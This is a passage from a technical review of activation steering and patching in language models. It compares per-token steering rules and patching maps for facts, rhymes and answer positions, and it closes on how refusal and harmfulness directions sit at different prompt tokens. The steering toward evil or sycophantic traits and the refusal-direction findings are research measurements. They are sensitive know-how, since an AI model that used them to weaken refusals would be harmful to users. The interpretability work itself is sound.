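| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1 | 27.8 | 50.6 |
| Most uncertain half | 28.1 | 54.0 | 26.1 | 53.1 |
| Least aligned half (CFP) | 24.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 57.0 |
| Drift-tracking, half (CLABS) | 23.9 | 56.2 | 22.3 | 56.3 |

CLABS left the text almost as fluent as no steering. Part of this advantage may come from steering fewer tokens than its nominal budget. The researchers confirmed that each rule stayed within four percentage points of its budget in the behaviour tests, where the toxicity prompts were highly toxic. Ordinary instructions lead to milder text, so unless the researchers recalibrated for them, CFP and CLABS would find fewer misaligned tokens and steer less, while the random rule would still steer half the tokens.

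The fear vector is a partial check, because its calibration prompts were already neutral. At half budget in Gemma, perplexity was 25.4 with CLABS and 33.1 with random choice, so the advantage is probably not just an artefact of calibration. But at that budget the judge usually preferred the unsteered answer under every rule, since an anxious tone rarely improves an answer.

The baseline for the preference scores is also weak, because base models often fail to answer at all. When asked how to become an author, for example, unsteered Gemma wrote that it had been writing for a while and did not know how to get published.

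Most of the benefit of CLABS seems to come from reacting to the current token rather than to the running shortfall. Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of CLABS in a toxicity test on Gemma, again at half budget. Steering with a constant probability lowered toxicity by 0.12, reacting to the running shortfall alone by 0.15, reacting to the current token alone by 0.21, and the full rule by 0.24. The last two results differ by little more than one standard deviation.

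Using one strength for every rule isolates the choice of tokens but makes the comparison with full steering less informative, because someone who finds a perplexity of 41.2 too high could steer every token at a lower strength. The comparison also omits the most obvious low-compute alternative, which is to steer the same number of tokens but take them all from the opening of the answer. Steering the opening worked well in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, so it is unclear how much of the lead over random choice would remain against that alternative.

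### Learning the strengths from a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* bases its pattern of edits on how prompting changes a model's activations. The model first writes an answer under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic. The researchers then run the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtract these activations from the original ones, token by token. The difference at each token is, in effect, the edit that the instruction made there.

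In Llama 3.2 3B, a sycophancy instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. It acted most on sentence markers and on branching points, where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. A steering vector added at constant strength instead makes the same change at every token.

The paper's replacement keeps a single direction z but lets the strength vary:

h + αλ(h)z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

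The function λ computes a strength for each token from that token's activation, and is zero wherever w·h + b is negative. The overall strength α remains adjustable. The researchers train z, w and b together, usually so that the steered activations match the prompted ones in the edited layer and every layer above it. They train only on answers in which the prompt worked, so the method does not learn from the prompt's failures.

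CFP and CLABS choose tokens by how far they are from the target. With these methods, the training data determine where to steer, which can lead to a strong edit at a full stop even if the full stop shows no sign of misalignment.

The researchers compared steering only the response with steering both the question and the response, on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The table shows how strongly the responses expressed the trait, out of 100, when they steered at one layer. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted α until each method had a coherence of 80.

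| Strength | Tokens that receive the vector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Response | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Constant | Question and response | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Learned per token | Response | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |
| Learned per token | Question and response | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Learning the strengths added 10 to 14 points, while including the question changed the result by at most four. With a training objective that makes the prompted answers more probable instead of matching activations, including the question added seven points in the smallest model, but the paper reports no substantial difference overall.

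Herbster and colleagues saw a much larger gain from also steering the prompt, but their prompts contained a malicious instruction. The questions here contain nothing that works against the trait, so steering their tokens as well adds little.

The learned strengths also matter less when the edit covers every layer. When coherence matched that of prompting, constant steering in all layers scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 in the three models, compared with 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 for learned strengths. Even when the added vector is constant, the later layers partly restore the uneven pattern that a prompt would produce.

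Both versions did well compared with prompting, which scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. On the AxBench concepts, steering all layers with learned strengths scored 0.87 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 in Gemma 2 9B, while prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08. Editing a single layer did not match prompting on the three traits at equal coherence.

### Decisions made at a single token

Toxicity, fear and sycophancy build up over a stretch of text, so a rule that misses one token can steer the next one instead. But a refusal or a choice of format may depend on a single token. In that case, a rule that steers that token half the time can change at most half the answers, however well it spreads its other edits. This is a serious objection to CLABS in particular, because its memory is empty when the answer begins, and the model may have complied with the request by the time drift has accumulated. A rule that acts only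 on generated tokens also cannot affect the prediction of the first one.

There is some evidence that steering only after the model drifts is too late, because a false claim is hard to correct once the model has written it. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to check Llama 2 7B Chat after every token for signs of an untruthful answer. When the classifiers detected such signs, the method deleted the last ten tokens and regenerated them with steering. This raised a combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 66.5 without steering to 80.6. Steering without deleting the tokens lowered the score to 62.1.

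Hu and colleagues also found that results depended on the task. Intervening only at the start of the answer was competitive for safety when the budget was small, but less so for general helpfulness. If safety depends largely on how the answer opens, a simple rule based on position can select the right tokens without using the text itself.

The objection is weaker against learned strengths, because training can teach the method to act before a decision. *Steer Like the LLM* tested this on format instructions such as adding a title, writing in JSON or avoiding commas. With one edited layer and training for probable answers, learned strengths produced the right format in 55 to 66 percent of cases across four models, compared with 11 to 19 percent for a constant strength, which was barely better than no steering.

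The constant vector may have been badly trained as well as badly placed, since these experiments fixed α at 1, the weak setting that Bao and colleagues replaced. A constant edit in every layer reached 37 to 69 percent, so an edit can control a format without varying in strength by token.

Written instructions still did better in most cases, at 62 to 86 percent. Some of them specify a number, such as three sections, which a single vector for "sections" cannot convey. When the instructions that specify a number were excluded, learned strengths in all layers beat prompting in three of the four models. But the test mixes formats determined at one point in the output, such as a title, with formats that must be maintained throughout, such as writing in lower case. Separate scores for the two kinds would show whether learned strengths can target a single decision.

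## What patching shows about where information sits

A steering edit has to change information the model represents internally, such as which language to answer in or how to treat a request. The dispute over where to steer is partly about which token holds that information at the layer being edited. Interpretability researchers study this with activation patching, mostly on facts and one-word answers.

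### Three runs and a map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and answers "Rome".
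3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher replaces the activation with the stored one. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If the patched run answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer. To measure smaller effects, one takes the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" in each run and computes

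recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

If the difference in scores is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of recovery, part of which is predictable. If the prompts differ in a single token, patching that token before the first layer restores the clean prompt, so recovery is 1. Patching the final prompt token after the last layer copies the clean prediction, so recovery is also 1. The experiment shows the layer at which patching the differing token stops working, the layer at which patching the final token starts working, and any other tokens where patching works in between.

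*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example from Phi-2. The prompt mentions a hot dog, and the unmodified model continues with "too spicy for the child". The patches come from a version about a cold dog. Patching "dog" at layer 2 removes the food meaning, and the model writes "panting heavily" instead. By layer 20, the same patch has no effect. Patching the next word, "was", leaves the food meaning intact at layer 2 but starts to remove it from layer 12, and at layer 20 the model writes "shivering in the cold". Patching "hot" has little effect even at layer 2, because attention in the first layer has already copied its content to "dog".

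### Causal tracing and attention knockout

The best-known maps of this kind concern facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored the clean activation at one token and one layer. They called this method causal tracing.

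Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the top layers also had a strong effect, which Meng and colleagues did not find surprising, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject's last token was the new finding, and it came mainly from the feed-forward blocks, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

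Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not when other tokens use them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention links instead of copying activations. Their method, attention knockout, stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a few neighbouring layers. They measured how far this lowered the probability of the right answer, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J.

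Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which state the relation (such as "is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and the relevant fact about the subject later. By then, the subject's last token holds a lot of information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues translated its activation into words, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject, such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" for Joe Montana.

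Once the last token has attended to the subject, changing the subject's activation in a higher layer has little effect on the answer, so an edit at the subject needs to be made in an earlier layer.

Later work suggests that the component responsible varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward blocks again mattered most at the last subject token, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. The study concentrated on that token, so it is weak evidence on whether the important position also varies.

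### How the method changes the map

The size of the peak at the subject depends heavily on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, using 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. They patched the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

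Researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by producing activations unlike any that occurred in training. In a separate task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Certain attention heads normally put 58 percent of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, these heads kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (26 and 21 percent).

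The choice of measure even affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by that for the subject's middle tokens:

| Alteration | Measured by probability | Measured by difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When patching uses swapped subjects, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle tokens if importance is measured by probability, but only slightly more important if it is measured by the difference in scores. When patching uses noise instead, the last token looks less important than the middle tokens by the difference in scores.

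Measuring the effects of patches in probability rather than logits tends to exaggerate the larger of two effects. Suppose only two answers are possible, and in the altered run the right answer's logit is 4 below the other's. A patch that closes 2 of those 4 logits raises the right answer's probability from about 2 to 12 percent, while a patch that closes all 4 raises it to 50 percent. The second effect is twice the first in logits but nearly five times as large in probability.

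Patching several layers together also inflates the peak. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens, measuring the difference in scores and patching single layers first. By these standards, there is sound evidence that the subject's last token matters, but only weak evidence that it matters far more than its neighbours.

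### From the keyword to the end of the prompt

Steering usually aims to change what a model does with a prompt, so studies of instructions are more relevant here than studies of facts. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a keyword. In one pair, both prompts list a glyph (sigma) and a fruit (orange) and ask for the value of one field. Changing the keyword from "glyph" to "fruit" changes the right answer from "sigma" to "orange".

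They copied the keyword's activations from one prompt into the other at each layer and recorded the flip rate, the share of answers that switched. In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the flip rate was high from the first layer up to a point they call the onset, then fell to nearly zero. The onset varied between tasks and models, but it came at about the same layer when the model had to do two steps, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter.

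Pola and Balasubramanian also patched the final prompt token in the 8-billion-parameter model. The flip rate was near zero before the onset and rose shortly after it, so the information seems to move from the keyword to the end of the prompt. The rate peaked below the keyword's, which they take as a sign that the final token has less influence. But patching the final token after the last layer copies the other run's prediction, so it should flip as many answers as replacing the keyword itself. The gap may therefore come from the experiment's setup. Their control patched tokens from the list of fields and changed no answers, but it could not have changed any, because those tokens come before the keyword.

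Other studies report the layers at which information moves between tokens in a similar way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model adds a number of days to a weekday. Patching the token for the starting day stops changing the answer after layers 15 to 17, and the result appears at the last token around layer 18.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, went further and identified what the final token holds at each stage. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that processes images and text. Each image shows a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asks for the letter inside one of the shapes, such as the star. They paired images and questions so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter.

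They then patched the colon that precedes the model's answer. Up to layer 20, the patch changed almost nothing. At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter from its own image, but from the panel that the other question pointed to. From layer 30, it gave the letter from the other image in at least 95 percent of cases. The colon therefore held a location first and the letter later. At layers 16 to 20, the word naming the shape held the location, though the effect there was weaker.

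Researchers could easily have mistaken the location for the letter in an experiment with only two possible answers. A steering vector therefore has to suit the layer as well as the token. At layer 25, a vector for the right panel would match the information at the colon, but a vector for a letter would not.

Gandikota and colleagues also confirmed that attention heads carry the location from the earlier text to the colon. When the researchers stopped 16 heads at the colon from attending to that text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8 percent of cases. Blocking 16 random heads from the same layers left the answer unchanged in 99.8 percent of cases.

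### Emotion and expertise

Many steering targets, such as tone or attitude, are spread over a whole passage, which makes them harder to locate than a keyword. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to these in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave ten models short accounts of personal experiences and asked each model to choose the writer's emotion from 13 options. They then copied the last token's activations from one account to another, five layers at a time.

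In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patches in the early layers had no effect, but patches from about layer 10 onward usually transferred the emotion. This may be because the last token begins to attend to the emotionally important words around layer 9. The other models also showed a transition around the middle layers.

Tak and colleagues chose the last token in advance because the model makes its prediction there. In Llama 3.2 1B, they also trained classifiers on the last five tokens and found that the emotion was easier to read at the later ones. The results show when the last token comes to represent the emotion. They don't show whether an earlier edit to other tokens would have worked, because Tak and colleagues did not patch the words of the account itself.

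In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. They generated 28 conversations about planning research, with speakers ranging from a high-school student to a professor. No speaker states any credentials, so the model has to infer expertise from how the speaker writes. The researchers examined the last token before the model's next turn, at every fourth layer of the model's 80.

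A classifier identified the partner's expertise most accurately at layer 8, where it was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. By layer 40, it did little better than chance. Patching, in contrast, had more effect at later layers. Okamoto and Sarti added the difference between two conversations' activations at one layer and measured how far this moved the output of a classifier at the last layer towards the other conversation, where 1 means all the way. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

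They conclude that the model encodes expertise early but uses it late, and that steering should act in the second half of the network. The early result is a useful warning against steering wherever a classifier works best. The late result is weaker evidence, because any patch has more effect on the last layer when fewer layers remain to change it, and because expertise was barely readable in the later layers, which makes a classifier there a doubtful measure. It is also unclear how much the patches changed what the model would write, since late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens but left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged overall.

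Like the emotion study, this one compares layers at a single token. The early patch may have failed because the model later gathered the same information again from the conversation tokens, which were not patched.

### A rule for choosing the token

The source token is the token where the information enters, and the reading token is the one that later collects it. The results suggest editing the source token in early layers and the reading token in later ones.

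| Study and model | Information | Source token | Reading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Projection*, Phi-2 | Whether the hot dog is food | Strong at layer 2, gone by layer 20 | From layer 12 |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama | Weekday | Until layers 15 to 17 | Result from about layer 18 |
| Gandikota and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) | Which panel to read | Layers 16 to 20, weakly | Layers 23 to 29 |
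| Tak and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Emotion | Not tested | From about layer 10 |
| Okamoto and Sarti, Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | Partner's expertise | Not tested | Mostly from layer 36 |

In the last three models, the reading token becomes the more important position between 45 and 64 percent of the way through the layers. Researchers often add steering vectors at middle layers too, so a small change in layer could change which token looks best. The rule also fits the reasoning feature from He and colleagues, which worked at the final prompt token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B.

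The rule is less helpful for a trait such as honesty, which may have no single source token. Such a trait also has no single reading token, since each token of a long answer attends to the prompt again. Patching studies with one-word answers can't show whether editing the first reading token is enough to steer the rest of a long answer.

### Where patching and steering disagree

The rule comes from patching, which is a different operation from steering. A patch replaces everything at a token, including anything that would have counteracted the new information. Steering adds a single direction and leaves the rest in place. It can also add far more of that direction than the model would produce on its own.

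Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the two at the same token and layer. They gave the models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer in the shuffled version by editing the activation at the final prompt token. They computed the steering vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts.

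The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer's score relative to the alternative's, as a percentage of the gain from patching the final token at the chosen layer and all later layers. "Natural size" means the vector was as long as the difference between the two versions' activations.

| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen, layer 7 (present to past tense) | Llama, layer 8 (English to Spanish) |
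|---|---|---|
| Patch at this layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Steering vector, tuned size | 54.4 | 82.4 |

Steering worked at these positions even though a patching map would show nothing there. The tuned vectors were 77 times the natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same length did slightly better than the task's steering vector, while a random one reached only 17.5 percent. This suggests that direction mattered in Qwen, but that several directions worked. In Llama, only the task's own steering vector worked.

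The rule predicts that the patch will fail, because layers 7 and 8 are probably too early for the final token to have collected the task from the examples. It wrongly predicts that steering will fail too. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared, unless they waited until late in the network. This suggests that steering works because the residual stream carries the vector to later layers, where it takes effect. An early edit at the reading token can therefore act as a late one if it is large enough. They tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there.

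Steering can fail where patching works. Tak and colleagues added directions for how a person judges a situation, such as how pleasant it is, to Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 9, this changed the predicted emotion as psychological theory would suggest. In the last layers it had no effect, even though patches there transferred the emotion reliably. In those layers, the directions for these judgements were almost unrelated to the directions for the emotions themselves. A patch copies the relevant information whatever its direction, so it can work in layers where a steering vector's direction is no longer relevant.

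In other cases, patching and steering agree. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports that steering vectors for two quantities worked in the same layers where patching had shown those quantities to matter. These were the middle layers for one quantity and later layers for the other.

In one case, Shih and colleagues also found that a small edit did as well as replacing the whole activation. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. At layer 12, they changed part of this state at its own token, using at most 16 directions, without changing the written text. In 80 to 91 percent of cases, the model calculated the next state from the edited value, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same kind. One or two directions were enough for the full effect. Adding only a single direction is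 therefore not a limitation when the information is this compact, but the researchers had trained the model to store the state at that token.

### Why success does not prove storage

A successful patch shows that the activation at a token can change the answer. The information may only be passing through that token, as information about the location passed through the colon in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments.

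Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best place to intervene. They changed 652 facts in GPT-J by editing its weights at different layers, then compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

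In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before the model could give her mother tongue. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. An edit may therefore succeed by changing a step the model needs, even if the fact is not stored there.

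Both studies concern layers more than tokens, and Hase and colleagues changed weights instead of activations. They also note that weight edits work better on average when optimized for the last subject token, as causal tracing would suggest. Tracing may therefore be more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer.

### An experiment to connect the two

To find out whether a patching map can guide steering, one would run both on the same model and prompts, at every combination of layer and token. A suitable task would have a clear source token and a long answer. For example, the prompts could ask for an answer in German or in French, with the name of the language in the middle of the prompt. Each position would receive five edits:

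1. Replace the whole activation h with the activation h′ from the other prompt.
2. Replace only the part along the steering direction, which gives h + ((h′ − h)·u)u, where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1.
3. Add the steering vector at its natural size.
4. Add it at a strength tuned for that position, so that every position suffers the same damage to fluency.
5. Add other vectors of the same length as in the fourth edit.

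If the first edit works and the second does not, the information lies outside the steering direction. If the fourth works and the third does not, steering depends on unnaturally large edits, as in Shih and colleagues' experiment. The fifth edit shows whether the direction matters. Each position would also need its own vector for a fair comparison.

The rule would hold for steering if the best token under the fourth edit changed from the language name to the final prompt token at about the same layer as it does under the first edit. If the final prompt token were best even in the early layers, patching maps would be a poor guide to where to steer. Scoring the answer's first and last sentences separately would also show whether the effect of one edit at the best token lasts for the whole answer.

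## When the deciding position differs between models and tasks

The advice to edit the source token in early layers and the reading token in later ones only helps if you know which token is the reading token. This could vary between models that do the same task equally well, and between tasks in the same model. Studies of rhyming verse, multiple-choice questions and refusals have compared tokens only a few positions apart, and a shift that small can determine whether an edit works.

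### Where a model keeps the rhyme of a couplet

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. One prompt gave the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," then a newline and the first words of the second line, "and hoped that". To end the second line on a rhyme, the model needs the sound of "fright" several tokens after that word. It can get the sound from "fright" itself, or from the newline if that position already carries information about the rhyme.

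Ma and Rui paired this prompt with one whose first line ends in "fear". They copied the activation at the last word or the newline from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one layer at a time. They counted the completions that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". Five prompt pairs with 20 samples each gave 100 completions for each combination of layer and token. As a control, they patched the last word with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. This almost never produced the new rhyme.

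In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of completions used the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word kept a strong effect through the upper layers, and patching the newline did almost nothing in any layer.

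The table shows the percentage of completions that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched one token in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of 14 models in which patching the newline changed more than 7 percent of the rhymes.

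In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. At the newline, three of them put at least 95 percent of their attention on the last word. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the newline, 57 percent of completions took the new rhyme, close to the 63 percent they got by replacing the newline's whole activation. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads individually would have missed the mechanism.

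An edit at the newline would therefore affect these models differently. In Gemma 3 27B, it can change the rhyme if it comes after the five heads have added the original rhyme to the newline. A moderate edit in an earlier layer leaves the last word unchanged, so the heads still add the original rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the edit also enters the KV cache, but later tokens get the rhyme from the last word, which the edit does not change.

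Ma and Rui checked this with difference-of-means vectors for pairs of rhymes. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the target rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time. In the other two models, steering the newline had no detectable effect, while steering the last word worked in every layer they tried.

The last word is the more dependable choice across models, provided the edit is made in an early enough layer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards a different rhyme. Steering the last word worked in all of them, usually in the lower layers, though less well in a few small models that rhyme poorly even without steering. Steering the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompts ended at the newline, so Prefix Steering with a span of one would have edited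 the newline, where steering has little effect in most of these models.

### Why the newline matters only in some models

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the newline, but patching the newline did nothing in the larger Gemma 3 12B and almost nothing in Llama 3.1 70B. How far ahead a model plans may matter too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that planning grows with scale in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but that even the large models seldom plan couplets far ahead. A model that retrieves the rhyme only near the end of the line would gain little from a copy of it at the newline.

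A copy of the information can also be present at a token without having any effect. Ma and Rui trained classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at single tokens. In the largest model of each family, predictions from the newline were clearly better than those from the token after it. Someone who chose the position by classifier accuracy might therefore steer the newline in all three models, which would fail in two of them.

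Even Gemma 3 27B can get the rhyme from the last word as well as the newline. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues cut attention to only one of them, but rhymed badly when they cut attention to both. An edit at one token can therefore leave a usable copy of the old rhyme at the other. Maar and colleagues suspect this is why steering the newline worked slightly less well than steering the last word.

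Models also split text into tokens differently, so a rule such as "steer the second-to-last token" would apply to different parts of the text in different models. Gemma treats the comma and the newline at the end of the line as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. The second-to-last token is therefore "fright" in Qwen and Llama but the comma in Gemma, where patching has almost no effect.

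*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found yet another deciding position. Anthropic researchers had reported that steering Claude 3.5 Haiku could change a rhyme only when applied at the newline before the line. Jacopin tried to reproduce this in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders, which break activations into features much as sparse autoencoders do. Each edit suppressed features for words with the natural rhyme and added a feature for another word. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, so the model predicted it at the final prompt token.

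Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The edit worked best at the final prompt token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. Editing at the newline had no effect in any of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit raised the new word's probability from almost zero to 48 percent.

Random features also had their largest effects at the final prompt token, although in Gemma none raised the probability of the word it most promotes above four in a million. Effects are large at that token partly because it feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, so a peak there doesn't show that the rhyme was already determined by then.

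In a further test, the prompt ended at the newline and the model wrote the whole line. In one set of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The edit's effect lasted for only one token, so scoring only the next word would have made the edit look successful.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who steered rhymes successfully from the last word of a line in models as small as 1 billion parameters, but the two studies used different kinds of vectors. Jacopin selected features for the words they make the model write, so those vectors represent "write this word next" and suit the token that predicts the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues averaged activations at the last word of lines with different rhymes, which gives vectors that represent the sound of a line's ending and suit the end of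 that line.

### One token before the end of a question

The best position also changes with the task. Maar and colleagues steered the same 23 models towards different answers to simple questions, intervening at the last word of the question, the question mark or the newline after it. The last word was usually best. But for questions with more than one plausible answer, the question mark was best in the Llama and Qwen models, even though steering their rhymes had worked mainly at the last word.

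Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, compared neighbouring tokens in a different task. They asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded which option the models made correct. Llama models often favoured option A. Classifiers could partly predict the correct letter from the question's tokens, before the model had written any options. Tang and colleagues then tried to move the answer from A to B in 200 questions from Llama 3.2 3B by steering one token near the end of the question.

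When the steering vector was a difference of means, steering the second-to-last token worked best in layers 11 to 15 and moved just over 22 percent of the answers to B at layer 13. Steering the final token had a weaker effect, which varied between layers without a clear pattern. Random vectors of the same length moved 8 to 10 percent of the answers at high strengths, so only a little over half of the best result depends on the vector's direction.

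The advantage of the earlier token also depended on how they made the vector. When they used the weights of a linear classifier instead of a difference of means, steering the final token in layers 1 and 2 moved 16 to 17 percent of the answers, which was much closer to the best result at the token before it. The effect declined in deeper layers. Testing only differences of means in the middle layers would have understated the effect of steering the final token.

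Tang and colleagues suggest that the final token works poorly because it is usually a question mark. Its activations vary little between questions, so a vector extracted there may contain little useful information. In the rhyme task, a Llama model of the same size also took the rhyme from the last word instead of the punctuation after it.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Classifiers generally predicted the answer's letter best from the final token, so that token's activations must vary with the answer. The question mark was also the best place to steer Llama models in some of Maar and colleagues' tests.

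Another possibility is that the earlier edit changes the question itself. The model predicts the end of the question from the second-to-last token, so editing that token while the model is still writing can add or replace words, which may lead to different options. The wording does change in some of the published examples. In one, a question about cells becoming specialized turns into one about cells dividing and forming new tissues.

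In another example, a question about the world's largest desert becomes one about the largest continent. The changed wording appears well before the second-to-last token, and editing that token in a finished question cannot change earlier words. Either the steering also acted on earlier tokens or the model rewrote the question afterwards, so the experiment may compare more than two single tokens. Repeating it with the same question text in every run would show how much of the advantage comes from the changed activations and how much from the new wording.

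### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

In a chat model, several template tokens come between the user's request and the answer. All of them can attend to the whole request, but they may represent different things about it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the request with the last template token, which is the final prompt token.

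Models refuse most harmful requests, which makes it hard to separate harmfulness from refusal in their activations. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request showed the harmfulness pattern.

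Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took similar measurements in newer models. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later token had a cosine similarity of 0.16. When both directions came from the end of the request, the similarity was 0.98. The 0.98 is weak evidence about the model, because the two directions came from overlapping sets of examples. But it means the term "refusal direction" is ambiguous unless one also gives the extraction position.

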